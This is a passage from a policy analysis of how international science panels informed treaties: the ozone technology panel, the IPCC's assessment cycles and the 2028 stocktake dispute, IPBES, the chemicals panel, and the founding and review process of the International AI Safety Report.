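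In London in June 1990, the parties adopted a new schedule "on the basis of assessments made pursuant to Article 6" (UNEP, *Annex I*, 1990). They tightened it again in Copenhagen in November 1992. The table shows when each limit was to take effect.

| Permitted CFC consumption (1986 = 100%) | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | July 1993 | – | – |
| 50% | July 1998 | January 1995 | – |
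| 25% | – | – | January 1994 |
| 15% | – | January 1997 | – |
| Zero | no date | January 2000 | January 1996 |

Some governments had wanted a faster phase-out than the one agreed in London. A British minister told Parliament that week that the European Community's position was a phase-out by 1997, or at least before 2000 (Hansard (1990)). According to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), a group of countries declared that they would phase out CFCs by 1997 regardless. The European Commission's representative said that it had accepted the common schedule reluctantly and looked to the next review, which the parties had set for 1992 with the stated aim of speeding up the schedule. Because a review was coming, these governments could accept a phase-out by 2000 and seek a faster one later, instead of having to choose between blocking the deal and giving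 up their demand. They did so two years later, after another scientific assessment in 1991.

For the timing condition, set-up and drafting together took the panels about nine months, and uptake took another eleven. The UN notified governments of the London decision on 7 September 1990 (UNEP 1991), and the decision took effect the following March. The evidence on what caused the ozone hole came a year or two too late for Montreal, but it was in time for the next decision because the treaty had scheduled further ones.

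Governments might well have tightened the limits without Article 6, given the alarm over the 1988 findings. But they would have had to agree to reopen the treaty and then wait for ratifications. The reviews also kept the panels' work relevant by showing them what the parties wanted to know next. At the London meeting, for example, the parties asked how much the substitutes would damage the ozone layer or warm the climate.

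### What the technology panel knew

Atmospheric scientists could estimate how much ozone a given level of chlorine would destroy, but they did not know whether an electronics factory could clean its circuit boards without CFC-113. Most of the engineers who did know worked for companies. The technology panel therefore organised its work by use, with separate groups for refrigeration, foams, solvents, aerosols and fire extinguishers. For the first review, 110 experts from 22 countries wrote the panel's report.

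The panel found that no single substance could replace CFC-113, but factories could use water, alcohol or plant-based solvents, or change the manufacturing process so that the boards needed no cleaning. Foam makers could cut their CFC use by 60–70% by 1993. Refrigeration would take longer, because replacing all existing equipment could take 15 to 20 years. The panel judged that the world could reduce its use of the five CFCs by 95–98% by 2000, and the synthesis estimated that the first 50% of the reduction would have little or no net cost.

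Ten years earlier, RAND and the Academy had thought the United States could manage cuts of 25% or 50% at most. The comparison is rough, since technology had improved and the Americans had already stopped using CFCs in spray cans, the easiest use to replace. But Parson's 2002 essay makes a good case that the experts' incentives had also changed. In 1979 a company that used CFCs had good reason to say it could not do without them. After the Montreal Protocol it faced a 50% cut, with calls for more, and needed alternatives quickly. The panel's groups offered it help from other companies' engineers, protection from antitrust law, and early news of which substitutes worked.

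Companies with a stake in the outcome may still slant their advice. After years of obstruction by CFC producers, negotiators distrusted their experts, and the parties admitted them only in 1990, after the first assessment. Most members came from firms that used the chemicals. The organisers chose people with overlapping expertise but conflicting interests, so that if an engineer exaggerated the merits of one substitute, competitors could spot it. Makers of alternatives wanted a fast transition, while users would have to pay if it went too fast.

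Parson found that the panel's estimates usually proved accurate or a little cautious. Its members also took what they learned back to their own industries, which made further reductions possible while the assessment was still under way. The method worked badly when companies believed they could still block controls, because they did not take part seriously and the resulting reports were technically weak. It also worked badly when a judgement could make or ruin a particular firm, because participants withheld information. Parson was recommending the model for climate policy, where he thought the IPCC had failed to attract similar participants, so his enthusiasm should be treated with some caution.

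The ozone panels were also closer to the negotiations than Velasco and colleagues recommend for expert bodies. Victor Buxton, a Canadian official who co-chaired the technology panel, also chaired the working group that considered the proposals for London, as UNEP's *Report Of The First Session Of The Third Meeting* shows. His dual role may have sped up the uptake of the panel's findings, and it does not seem to have damaged the panel's reputation.

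The ozone case complicates the evidence dilemma. Governments acted in 1987 before they had firm evidence, and they did adopt a bad rule, under which chlorine would have more than doubled. But the rule was easy to change, and it gave companies a reason to reveal what they knew, which provided much of the evidence for a better one. A few years of weak limits were also less dangerous for ozone than they would be for some other risks, because damage to the ozone layer builds up over decades.

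Velasco and colleagues write that earlier panels never fully confronted how to use private-sector expertise while managing conflicts of interest, though the technology panel seems to be an exception. Ho and colleagues list UNEP's scientific panel among the precedents for a commission on frontier AI, but the technology panel may be the closer match because companies hold so much of the evidence. However, the companies that build frontier models are in the position of the CFC producers, whom the parties at first excluded, rather than the users who did most of the panel's work.

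## Climate: the IPCC and the treaty calendar

Soon after the 1985 Vienna Convention on ozone, Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, began seeking support for a similar convention on greenhouse gases. Governments decided to create an assessment body first, the IPCC, which held its first meeting in November 1988. A climate convention followed in 1992. The IPCC has completed six assessments, but its member governments have still not agreed, after almost three years, on when to publish the seventh.

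### Why governments wanted their own panel

UNEP, the WMO and the International Council of Scientific Unions, a non-governmental federation, held workshops on climate change at Villach, Austria, in 1980, 1983 and 1985. Scientists at the third workshop concluded that the first half of the 21st century would bring a larger rise in global temperature than any in human history. They urged scientists and policymakers to start examining possible responses together. Agrawala (1997) argues in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* that climate science was by then probably as strong as ozone science had been when governments signed the Vienna Convention.

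Climate action had much weaker political support than ozone protection. No group of influential governments was already pressing for a climate treaty, and limits on fossil fuels would affect whole economies, whereas CFCs came from a handful of companies. The Villach scientists were mostly from rich countries and spoke only for themselves.

In July 1986 the three sponsors set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, and each named two experts to it. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist and one of the six, later recalled that it had "no money and no muscle". It had no duty to report to governments or even to its sponsors' governing bodies, and one observer compared its members to private consultants. With a foundation grant, it held two workshops in 1987, where participants proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1 °C per decade. Agrawala objects that the science could not support such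 a general threshold, and that scientists were not specially qualified to decide how much warming is tolerable. The workshop papers came out in 1990, when the IPCC's first report eclipsed them.

Meanwhile, Tolba had written to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, to urge action. An interagency board discussed the letter in 1986 and could not agree on a reply. The White House considered the evidence inconclusive and the remedies expensive. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency liked the idea of a convention but wanted governments to help settle the disputed science first. The Department of Energy dismissed the Villach report because it was "not prepared by government officials". It had also tried, with little success, to promote its own assessment at Villach. The agencies compromised on an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science, which suited both officials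 who wanted delay and those who hoped for a treaty later. The WMO's Executive Council adopted the idea in June 1987, under strong American influence.

A government under pressure to act had offered a scientific committee, as had happened with UNSCEAR three decades earlier. In a review of research on climate governance, Allan describes the IPCC's creation as a move to "reassert governmental control" over the science. *Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, also gives control as a likely American motive, and notes that the United States chaired the working group on policy responses. Bolin had a better argument for the same design. "Don't you think global credibility demands global representation?" he asked a sceptical colleague. Many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and officials had not taken part.

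Both motives pointed to a panel whose members were states, so it is hard to say which mattered more. According to Agrawala, the WMO passed its resolution a year before the hot American summer of 1988 and the Toronto conference that June, which rules out the popular explanation that the IPCC was a response to them.

### A first report in time for Rio

The new panel elected Bolin chairman and divided its work among three groups, on climate science, impacts and policy responses. Governments approved its first assessment in August 1990. The science group warned that, if emissions continued unchecked, the world would warm faster in the next century than at any time in the past 10,000 years. Governments began negotiating a convention in February 1991 and signed it in June 1992 at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. They promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but accepted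 no binding limits on their emissions.

On the timing condition, the process took five years from the WMO resolution: 17 months for set-up, 21 for drafting and 22 for uptake. The summit provided a fixed date to aim for, and the IPCC published an update in 1992, shortly before the signing.

The IPCC worked quickly partly because it had few rules. The science and impacts groups could choose their own form of peer review, and the policy group didn't have to use any. Only 14 countries from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, attended the first session. Brazil and Mexico distrusted a process in which developing countries had so small a part, and they also saw climate change as a question of economic development. They pressed for the UN General Assembly to run the treaty negotiations, which UNEP and the WMO had hoped to keep small and technical. After the Assembly took over, the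 negotiators and the scientists worked in separate organisations with separate calendars.

### Drafting, review and approval

The IPCC does no research of its own. Its members are governments, which decide by consensus in plenary sessions, and unpaid scientists write the reports. The seventh assessment formally began in July 2023, but more than two years passed before the authors started work. Experts first draft an outline of each main report, a stage called scoping, and governments then negotiate the outline. They agreed on all three outlines in February 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). Governments and other organisations could then nominate authors, and the IPCC's scientific leaders made their selection by August 2025.

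The authors send a first draft to outside experts, revise it, then send a second draft to both experts and governments. For one of the three reports in the 1995 assessment, 700 experts from 58 countries took part in the first round. The authors have to consider the comments but largely decide for themselves how to respond.

At the end of the process, government delegates meet the authors and go through the summary for policymakers line by line. A sentence stays in only if no government objects. Delegates accept the much longer underlying report without negotiating its wording. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 700 selected authors, thousands of reviewers and around 8,000 pages for the sixth assessment. The summary of the final report is 34 pages long.

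Line-by-line approval can get heated. The meeting in Sundsvall, Sweden, where governments approved the first assessment ended a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates crowded around the podium shouting at each other. Small island states push for stronger warnings, and oil producers for more emphasis on uncertainty. Rich and poor countries argue over whether to stress past emissions or future ones. Agrawala points out that the competing statements are often all true, so scientific evidence can't settle which to use. The approved text tends to be cautious, and critics think such consensus reports understate risk. Usually only one or two governments hold up a text, and Agrawala suggested in 1997 that a large majority should be enough to approve it, but governments have kept the consensus rule.

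Buck and colleagues observe that countries in the UN climate negotiations, which work by consensus as the IPCC does, rarely question an IPCC summary they have already approved. A delegate who wants to dispute the basic science has to explain why their own government accepted it. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the talks on the 1992 climate convention, thought the IPCC had also educated many officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate. By 1995, 98 countries from outside the OECD were attending IPCC sessions.

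Approval can also catch mistakes that peer review misses. In July 1995 governments refused for the first time to approve a working group's report. In one chapter, economists had valued a human life at $1.5 million in OECD countries and $150,000 in developing ones. Agrawala suspects that the authors had brushed aside critical comments during review. Governments approved the report three months later.

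The more serious drawback is how long each assessment cycle takes. The dates in the table come from the climate news site Carbon Brief's April 2026 *Q&A* on the dispute over the seventh assessment. Each cycle is measured from its formal start to its last report.

| Assessment | Start | Timetable agreed | Last report | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nov 1988 | June 1989 | Aug 1990 | 1 year 9 months |
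| Second | Feb 1992 | June 1993 | Dec 1995 | 3 years 10 months |
| Third | Sept 1997 | Oct 1998 | Sept 2001 | 4 years |
| Fourth | Apr 2002 | Nov 2003 | Nov 2007 | 5 years 7 months |
| Fifth | Apr 2008 | Oct 2009 | Nov 2014 | 6 years 7 months |
| Sixth | Oct 2015 | Sept 2017 | Mar 2023 | 7 years 5 months |
| Seventh | July 2023 | not yet | 2029 (planned) | about 6 years |

The pandemic and an unusual number of special reports slowed the sixth assessment, but each earlier cycle had also taken longer than the one before. *Origin and Design* attributes some of the added time to the IPCC's vulnerability to charges of political influence. The IPCC answered such charges with more detailed procedures, which complicated and slowed the process. An "IPCC for AI" could therefore be fast at first and slow down as governments came to care more about its findings.

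The negotiators noticed the problem early. In May 1994 Raúl Estrada, the Argentine diplomat who had succeeded Ripert, complained that the IPCC had a "Dr. Frankenstein Syndrome". He said it had helped bring the convention to life, but when the convention asked for food, the IPCC replied that it had its own programme of work. He gave the example of a workshop planned for April, before the negotiators' August meeting, which the IPCC had postponed to October.

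The IPCC responded with shorter documents. It could prepare a special report on a single question in one to two years, and it delivered one in time for the first conference of the convention's parties in March 1995. It also introduced technical papers, which took about six months. These could use only material from assessments that governments had already accepted, so they needed no new line-by-line approval. Technical papers work well when negotiators need an existing finding in a more convenient form, but they can't provide new science.

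### Did the reports lead to the agreements?

The timing of climate agreements is weak evidence that IPCC reports prompted them. The convention followed the 1990 assessment, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 followed the second, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 followed the fifth. Several governments also adopted stricter targets after the 2018 special report on 1.5 °C of warming. But the parties to the convention have met nearly every year since 1995, so almost any report will have some agreement a year or two after it. The assessments of 2001 and 2007 also don't fit the pattern. The United States abandoned the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001, the same month the IPCC finished the last of that assessment's three main reports, and the Copenhagen conference ended without a binding treaty two years after the 2007 assessment.

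The first pair is the most convincing. Ripert told Agrawala that governments would "definitely not" have concluded the 1992 convention without the IPCC. Agrawala gives this weight because Ripert was a diplomat with no scientific stake in the panel, although he had chaired one of its committees. The details support him. The IPCC's policy group had already discussed what a convention might contain, which gave the negotiators a starting point, and Bolin briefed them at every session. There was also less public pressure that could explain the outcome than there had been over fallout. Warrilow (2017), who advised the British government on climate science from 1988 to 2016, writes that scientists were the first to alert politicians to the threat.

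The IPCC's second assessment can't have caused the negotiations that led to the Kyoto Protocol, because governments agreed in Berlin in April 1995 to negotiate emission limits by 1997, and the assessment was not complete until December 1995. It may have strengthened the negotiations, though. It concluded that the evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate, and Tim Wirth, the chief American negotiator, used this finding to argue for a legally binding treaty. Agrawala adds that by 1997 interest had faded in the other two conventions linked to the Earth Summit, on biodiversity and desertification, while climate change stayed prominent, and gives the second assessment part of the credit. That is possible, but climate change would probably have stayed prominent anyway because it threatened the oil and coal industries.

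Governments had also set the deadline for the Paris Agreement in advance, at a conference in 2011. Carbon Brief notes that the fifth assessment has received credit for the agreement's main goal, to hold warming "well below" 2 °C and try to limit it to 1.5 °C. That credit is easier to defend for the 2 °C limit than for 1.5 °C. Small island states had campaigned for 1.5 °C for years, and the assessment contained comparatively little research on it. When governments adopted 1.5 °C as an aim in Paris, they also asked the IPCC to report on what it would involve.

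The report they received in October 2018, *Global Warming of 1.5 °C*, therefore followed a decision, but it also helped to produce others. The report found that keeping warming to 1.5 °C would require global carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around 2050. Within a week the British government had asked its official climate advisers to reconsider the national target, and in June 2019 Parliament adopted net zero by 2050. That uptake time of eight months was much shorter than any treaty's. The international response was weaker. At the UN climate conference in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the meeting "welcome" the report.

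In each of these cases the IPCC probably had more influence on what governments agreed than on whether they met to negotiate. But the IPCC estimates that the world emitted 54% more greenhouse gases in 2019 than in 1990, the year of its first assessment. Emissions might have grown even faster without the IPCC, though nobody can measure how much faster. Three decades of increasingly confident reports did not stop the growth, whereas the parties to the Montreal Protocol took less than three years to go from agreeing on a 50% cut in CFCs to agreeing on a complete phase-out.

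Agrawala thinks the difference has little to do with the quality of the assessments. Fossil fuels are far more central to the economy than CFCs, and by 1990 most OECD governments and major industry groups no longer opposed strong ozone controls, while the American fossil-fuel lobby was still fighting a binding climate agreement. The lobby sent people to IPCC sessions, combed through the drafts and paid for campaigns against the findings and their authors. Agrawala takes this as indirect evidence that the reports mattered, and it at least shows that the lobby thought they did. The first assessment came early enough for the decision it was meant to inform, and most governments believed its science, but they were still free to settle on a weak agreement.

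### The seventh assessment and the 2028 stocktake

Under the Paris Agreement, countries set their own targets. Every five years they review their collective progress in a "global stocktake", which is meant to inform the next round of targets. The stocktake resembles the Montreal Protocol's scheduled reviews, but the Paris parties can't tighten one another's limits and do not convene the experts. They can only invite the IPCC to align its reports with the stocktake, as they did in 2023.

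The first stocktake ended in December 2023, nine months after the IPCC completed its sixth assessment. Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute that supports the 1.5 °C limit, says the assessment was vital to the stocktake's call for a transition away from fossil fuels. The institute's chief executive, Bill Hare, told Carbon Brief that IPCC scientists had attended the workshops and challenged countries' arguments. If so, their presence may have mattered as much as the written assessment.

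The second stocktake is due to end at the climate summit in November 2028. Stocktakes happen every five years and IPCC assessments every six or seven, so the IPCC knew their schedules would diverge. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, recounts that in 2017 the panel considered shortening its cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping it at seven and writing special reports for the stocktakes. The group that studied these options deadlocked.

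In January 2024 governments agreed to finish the seventh assessment in 2029, but they could not agree on dates for the three main reports that precede its final synthesis. They failed again at each of the next five meetings. By the last of these, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, they had narrowed the options to four.

| | Climate science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
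| Option 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |
| Option 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| Option 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |

The fastest and slowest dates for the mitigation report, on how to cut emissions, are only ten months apart, but the November 2028 summit falls between them. The stocktake's technical phase, when experts and officials examine the evidence, ends in June 2028, and under all four options only the climate science report would be ready by then. A mitigation report in September would leave two months before ministers have to agree on conclusions. Governments will have read the drafts, which helps, but Matti Goldberg, a former UN climate official, told Carbon Brief that some countries would call two months too short for so big a report.

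*IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) lists Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya among the countries resisting a 2028 deadline. They argue developing countries need more time to publish research, review drafts and coordinate their comments. Kenya's representative says the faster schedule would shut out scientists whose work has not yet been published. Saudi Arabia adds that the IPCC's mandate is broader than supplying the stocktake.

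The complaint about participation dates back to at least 1997, when Agrawala described how the IPCC generalised from research in a few rich countries and how little its travel grants had done to change this. But the Least Developed Countries and the small island states, which include many of the countries with the fewest scientists, have mostly joined richer countries in asking for the earlier schedule, which would deliver the reports in 2028. Supporters of that schedule also point out that it is less compressed than it looks, because the seventh assessment has fewer special reports than the sixth. Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", while calling some of the concerns about inclusion legitimate. That seems fair, since an oil exporter can make a sound argument about Kenyan scientists and still benefit from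 a late report on cutting emissions.

The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that publication in 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes the Addis Ababa meeting as the last session at which governments could have agreed on a timetable that fitted the stocktake. Skea suspended the meeting without a decision on the timetable or the budget. The two disputes had become linked, because paying for an authors' meeting in a given month favours one schedule over another. Without a budget for 2027, the IPCC would have had to stop much of its work at the end of December.

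Governments met again online and settled the budget on 4 December, but put off the timetable until a session in Singapore in March 2027, as reported in Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). In Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting, Skea calls the partial budget a "severe compromise". More than 30 African countries had warned that poor connections and time differences would make it hard to take part online, and a negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten managed to. Authors are still drafting all three reports, but Skea's deadline will pass without an agreement.

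The consensus rule that makes the IPCC's summaries hard to dispute also lets a few governments block its calendar. If the later reports miss the stocktake, countries can use other sources, such as UNEP's annual review of the gap between climate pledges and what is needed. The IPCC also plans a special report on cities for 2027. Hare worries that missing the stocktake would let in "other sources of so-called science". The ozone negotiators had that problem before 1986, when each side could pick the assessment it preferred.

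## Biodiversity: a panel founded twenty years after its treaty

At the Earth Summit in June 1992, governments also signed the Convention on Biological Diversity. They agreed to conserve the variety of living things, use it sustainably and share the benefits of genetic resources fairly. The IPCC predated the summit by four years (Andresen and Rosendal, 2017), but biodiversity had no such panel until April 2012, when governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). By then they had missed one global target for slowing biodiversity loss and adopted twenty more. They would not fully meet any of the twenty.

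### Why the convention had no panel

Conservation biologists, many of them North American, had done much to put biodiversity on the international agenda. Most rich countries wanted a traditional conservation treaty that would protect species-rich places. But an estimated four-fifths of the world's biodiversity is in developing countries, whose governments feared limits on the use of their land. They also had fewer scientists to send to an expert body, and the available science barely addressed their economic concerns. Futhazar (2016), in *From Climate to Biodiversity*, adds that biodiversity is tied to particular territories, so sovereignty over natural resources was also a major concern in the later talks about IPBES.

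Developing countries accepted a scientific body only after richer ones dropped a plan to include a list of globally important biodiversity in the treaty. Every party can send a delegation to this body, the Subsidiary Body on Scientific, Technical and Technological Advice (SBSTTA). Delegates discuss papers from the convention's secretariat and negotiate draft decisions, rather than assessing evidence as the IPCC does. The conference of the parties then often negotiates the drafts again.

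One country at first sent only scientists to SBSTTA, found that diplomats outmanoeuvred them, and began sending negotiators as well. In 2006 SBSTTA's past, present and future chairs warned that politics would eventually squeeze science out of the discussions. When SBSTTA took up biofuels the following year, some delegations dismissed the secretariat's paper as biased, and many of the central points were left in square brackets, which mark text governments have not agreed on. In one survey, only about a third of the delegates who replied considered the secretariat's information politically neutral.

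Koetz, Bridgewater and colleagues (2008), in *The role of the Subsidiary Body on Scientific, Technical and Technological Advice*, consider SBSTTA's political role inherent. If they are right, reforming SBSTTA would not have given the convention an independent review of the evidence, so someone else had to provide one.

### An assessment without governments

Scientists made a first attempt with the Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1993 to 1995. The second, the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, was much more ambitious. The UN Secretary-General commissioned it in 2000, according to UNEP, and more than 1,400 experts, nearly all unpaid, completed it in 2005 at a cost of about $25 million. They organised it around "ecosystem services", the benefits people get from nature, such as clean water, pollination and flood protection.

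The organisers decided not to run the assessment through an official intergovernmental process. Wells, Grossman and Navajas (2006), in *Terminal Evaluation of the UNEP/GEF Project "Millennium Ecosystem Assessment"*, an independent evaluation for UNEP, concluded that this helped attract scientists and left the project free to put business and civil society groups on its board. But the decision also left politicians in rich and poor countries largely unaware of the work or uninvolved in it. At the convention's 2006 conference, a surprising number of delegations seemed not to know about local assessments under way in their own countries. The secretariat closed just as the main reports came out, with too little money left to promote them.

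Wells and colleagues found "little evidence so far" that the assessment had a significant direct impact on policy. They were writing only about a year after it was published, which is early to judge, but the International Science Council reports that a British House of Commons committee came to a similar conclusion in 2007. The Royal Society was somewhat more positive, telling the committee's inquiry that the assessment had affected policy in Britain, the European Union and internationally.

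The assessment influenced decisions under the biodiversity convention and the Ramsar Convention on wetlands, and its regional study for southern Africa informed South Africa's first national strategy for sustainable development. The term "ecosystem services" became part of IPBES's name. The scientists changed how officials described the problem, but there is much less evidence that they changed how officials acted. In the terms of Cash and colleagues, the assessment had plenty of credibility but less salience, because it offered few tools a ministry could use. Governments that had taken no part also had little reason to feel bound by it.

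### From Putrajaya to Panama

Some members of the assessment's board wanted to repeat it at regular intervals, as the IPCC does with its assessments. In November 2008 governments met in Putrajaya, Malaysia, to discuss a permanent panel. UNEP argued that the IPCC had validated climate science and "impelled an international response", and that a similar push might help reverse the decline of nature (UN News, *Countries discuss possible UN-backed global body to tackle biodiversity*, 2008). The IPCC's record better supports the claim that it validated the science than the claim that it impelled a response.

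Governments meeting in Busan, South Korea, agreed in June 2010 that a platform should be established. The UN General Assembly "took note" of this in December. According to IPBES, the UN's lawyers advised that taking note was not enough to make the platform a UN body, and participating states set it up themselves in Panama City in April 2012.

Futhazar describes how IPBES had to find a place among conventions and UN agencies that had worked on biodiversity for decades. Its members copied some of the IPCC's procedures almost word for word, though they kept insisting that IPBES was not an IPCC for biodiversity. Their delegates approve summaries line by line, as the IPCC's do. The members also gave IPBES extra jobs, including training, developing policy tools and listing research priorities.

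IPBES borrowed its rules from the IPCC but took longer to get started. It held its first plenary in January 2013, 31 months after the Busan meeting, and approved its first assessment 37 months later. The IPCC had taken 17 months to reach its first plenary and another 21 to approve its first assessment. IPBES members had to agree on every rule by consensus, and Futhazar notes that the procedures required long negotiations even with a model to copy.

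### What governments took from the assessments

The first assessment was on pollinators. In 2014, before it was finished, critics complained in the journal *Nature* that scientists with ties to the pesticide industry were leading chapters. IPBES then adopted a conflict-of-interest policy modelled on the IPCC's. Futhazar doubts that it is strict enough, because experts' declarations stay secret and IPBES alone decides whether a conflict exists.

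Governments approved the assessment in February 2016. Its best-known finding was that more than three-quarters of the leading types of food crops depend at least partly on animals for pollination. In December the parties to the convention adopted a decision on what the findings meant for their work, and a group of countries led by the Netherlands formed a coalition to protect pollinators. Ten months is a short uptake time, but neither step obliged anyone to do much. The toughest measure of those years was the European Union's 2018 ban on outdoor use of three neonicotinoid insecticides. It was based on reviews by the EU's food safety agency and extended restrictions introduced in 2013, before IPBES had issued any reports. Regulators needed evidence about particular chemicals on particular crops, which a global review could hardly supply.

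The Global Assessment of May 2019 suited its users better. It estimated that about a million species faced extinction, ranked the direct causes, and found that governments would miss most of their targets for 2020. The parties were due to adopt new targets in October 2020, but the pandemic delayed the decision until December 2022, when they agreed on the Kunming–Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, with 23 targets for 2030. The framework's opening section cites the Global Assessment and repeats its extinction estimate and ranking of causes. Each cause has at least one matching target.

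| Direct cause, largest impact first | Matching targets for 2030 |
|---|---|
| Changes in the use of land and sea | Plan the use of all areas; restore 30% of degraded areas; protect 30% of land and sea |
| Direct exploitation, such as fishing and logging | Make the harvest and trade of wild species sustainable, safe and legal |
| Climate change | Minimise its effects on biodiversity |
| Pollution | Halve the nutrients lost to the environment and the overall risk from pesticides |
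| Invasive alien species | Halve the rate at which they are introduced and become established |

The match is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because the Millennium Assessment had named the same five causes in 2005 and the targets of 2010 already dealt with all of them. IPBES's Global Assessment did not propose the most famous number, protecting 30% of land and sea. Conservation groups and a coalition of governments had campaigned for it. IPBES published its detailed assessment of invasive species in September 2023, nine months after governments had agreed to halve the rate at which those species arrive. The assessments gave negotiators an agreed account of how bad things were and why, which saved them an argument, but governments decided how ambitious the targets would be through political bargaining.

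Governments can still dispute an assessment after it has been approved. In December 2024 IPBES members approved two more assessments, one on how biodiversity, water, food, health and climate affect each other, and one on the underlying causes of biodiversity loss. In *Parties bicker over IPBES' transformative change and nexus assessments*, Lim (2025) describes SBSTTA's discussion of them the following October. Most countries wanted to "welcome" the assessments, but Argentina, Brazil, Russia and later India would only "take note of" them. Argentina called them unbalanced and too prescriptive, Brazil worried that other countries might use them to justify trade barriers, and Russia complained of uneven coverage of the world's regions. SBSTTA sent the draft decision on to the full conference with only three of its ten paragraphs agreed.

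All four countries belong to IPBES, whose plenary had approved the summaries by consensus ten months earlier. Buck and colleagues observed that governments rarely question an IPCC summary they have already approved, but that evidently isn't true of every panel. The subject may explain some of the difference. The second assessment blamed concentrated wealth and power for the loss of biodiversity, and a government can accept all the figures on declining species without accepting that explanation.

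### What the delay cost

The decision most likely to have suffered from the lack of a panel was the parties' 2002 promise of "a significant reduction" in the rate of biodiversity loss by 2010. They had not agreed what the current rate was or how large a reduction would count as significant, and the Millennium Assessment was three years from completion.

It is less clear that a panel would have fixed it. Wells and colleagues write that the Millennium Assessment's staff tried hard to produce a quantitative baseline but failed because global environmental data were poor. A panel founded in 1988 would have faced the same gaps. It might have spent the 1990s pressing for better monitoring, as IPBES now does through its research priorities, and that could have made a measurable target possible by 2002. This is the best argument that the late start did harm.

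The twenty targets of 2010 were more specific. In one, governments promised that by 2020 they would end, phase out or reform subsidies that harm biodiversity, so they evidently knew about the damage. In 2020 the convention's secretariat found that the world had fully met none of the targets.

The 2022 framework is a fairer test, since governments had a full IPBES assessment when they wrote it. They held the first review of progress in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026, using a report prepared for the convention, so they did not need to wait for IPBES's second global assessment, due in 2028. The review found the world off track to meet the 23 targets, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). Rich countries had also failed to keep their promise to give developing countries at least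 $20 billion a year by 2025, and Xinhua's *Yerevan Pathway charts course for biodiversity action, but challenges remain* (2026) describes finance as one of the main obstacles. "We cannot protect nature while continuing to finance its destruction," said Astrid Schomaker, the convention's executive secretary. A panel could not have told governments any of this sooner.

An earlier panel might have helped create political will. Ripert credited the IPCC with educating climate officials, and biodiversity officials went twenty years without a similar education. But greenhouse gas emissions rose even with the IPCC's work. Because the biodiversity panel was founded late, the convention probably spent most of a decade under a target that nobody could measure. It is much harder to show that the delay led to the loss of many species, because governments also fell short when the targets were clear and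 the evidence was good.

Governments are now trying to add a panel to another group of treaties, on hazardous waste, pesticides, persistent pollutants and mercury, the oldest of which dates from 1989. They decided in 2022 to create a science panel on chemicals, waste and pollution and formally established it on 20 June 2025. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026), members elected a chair at the first plenary in Geneva but could not agree on rules of procedure, so they adopted no agenda and set up no trust fund. Colombia proposed using the UN Environment Assembly's rules for the week, but Saudi Arabia and Russia were among those opposed. Both have also resisted the faster IPCC timetable. Ninety members sent representatives to informal talks on the rules in Bangkok in October, according to Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome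 of the Informal Technical Meeting* (2026), and the first session has yet to resume. The panel still has no work programme more than four and a half years after governments decided to create it, and there is little or no safety data for most of the 350,000 chemicals in use.

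## The International AI Safety Report

An international review of frontier AI went from commission to first publication in six months, much faster than the chemicals panel. In November 2023, countries attending the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, became its chair. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out the following May. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, and Bengio and colleagues published the second a year later. Between the two full editions, they published two shorter papers called Key Updates.

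| Published | Publication | Occasion or subject |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim version, 75 experts | Seoul summit |
| January 2025 | First full edition, 96 experts | Paris summit |
| October 2025 | First Key Update | New capabilities and the risks they affect |
| November 2025 | Second Key Update | Safeguards and risk management |
| February 2026 | Second full edition, over 100 experts | Delhi summit |

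The interim International AI Safety Report took six months to set up and draft. The IPCC took 38 months to get from its founding resolution to an approved assessment, and IPBES took 68. The comparison is a little unfair because the interim report was openly provisional, but even the first full edition took only 14 months.

The British government saved time by providing staff from its new AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), who shared the secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The report covered only general-purpose AI, and each AI summit provided a target date, as the Rio summit had done for the IPCC. Governments do not approve the text, so there was no approval session to prepare for.

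The two institutes still ran the secretariat for the 2026 edition, and the British Crown owns the copyright. This arrangement was quick to set up, but the report depends on one government's continued interest. By contrast, a standing conference of many states hosted the test-ban seismologists.

### Comment without a veto

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, under Bengio and two lead writers. They sent early drafts to specialists on each subject, then a full draft to three groups of reviewers: senior researchers; companies and civil society organisations; and the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members were nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers considered all the comments and made the changes they thought appropriate, and Bengio had final responsibility.

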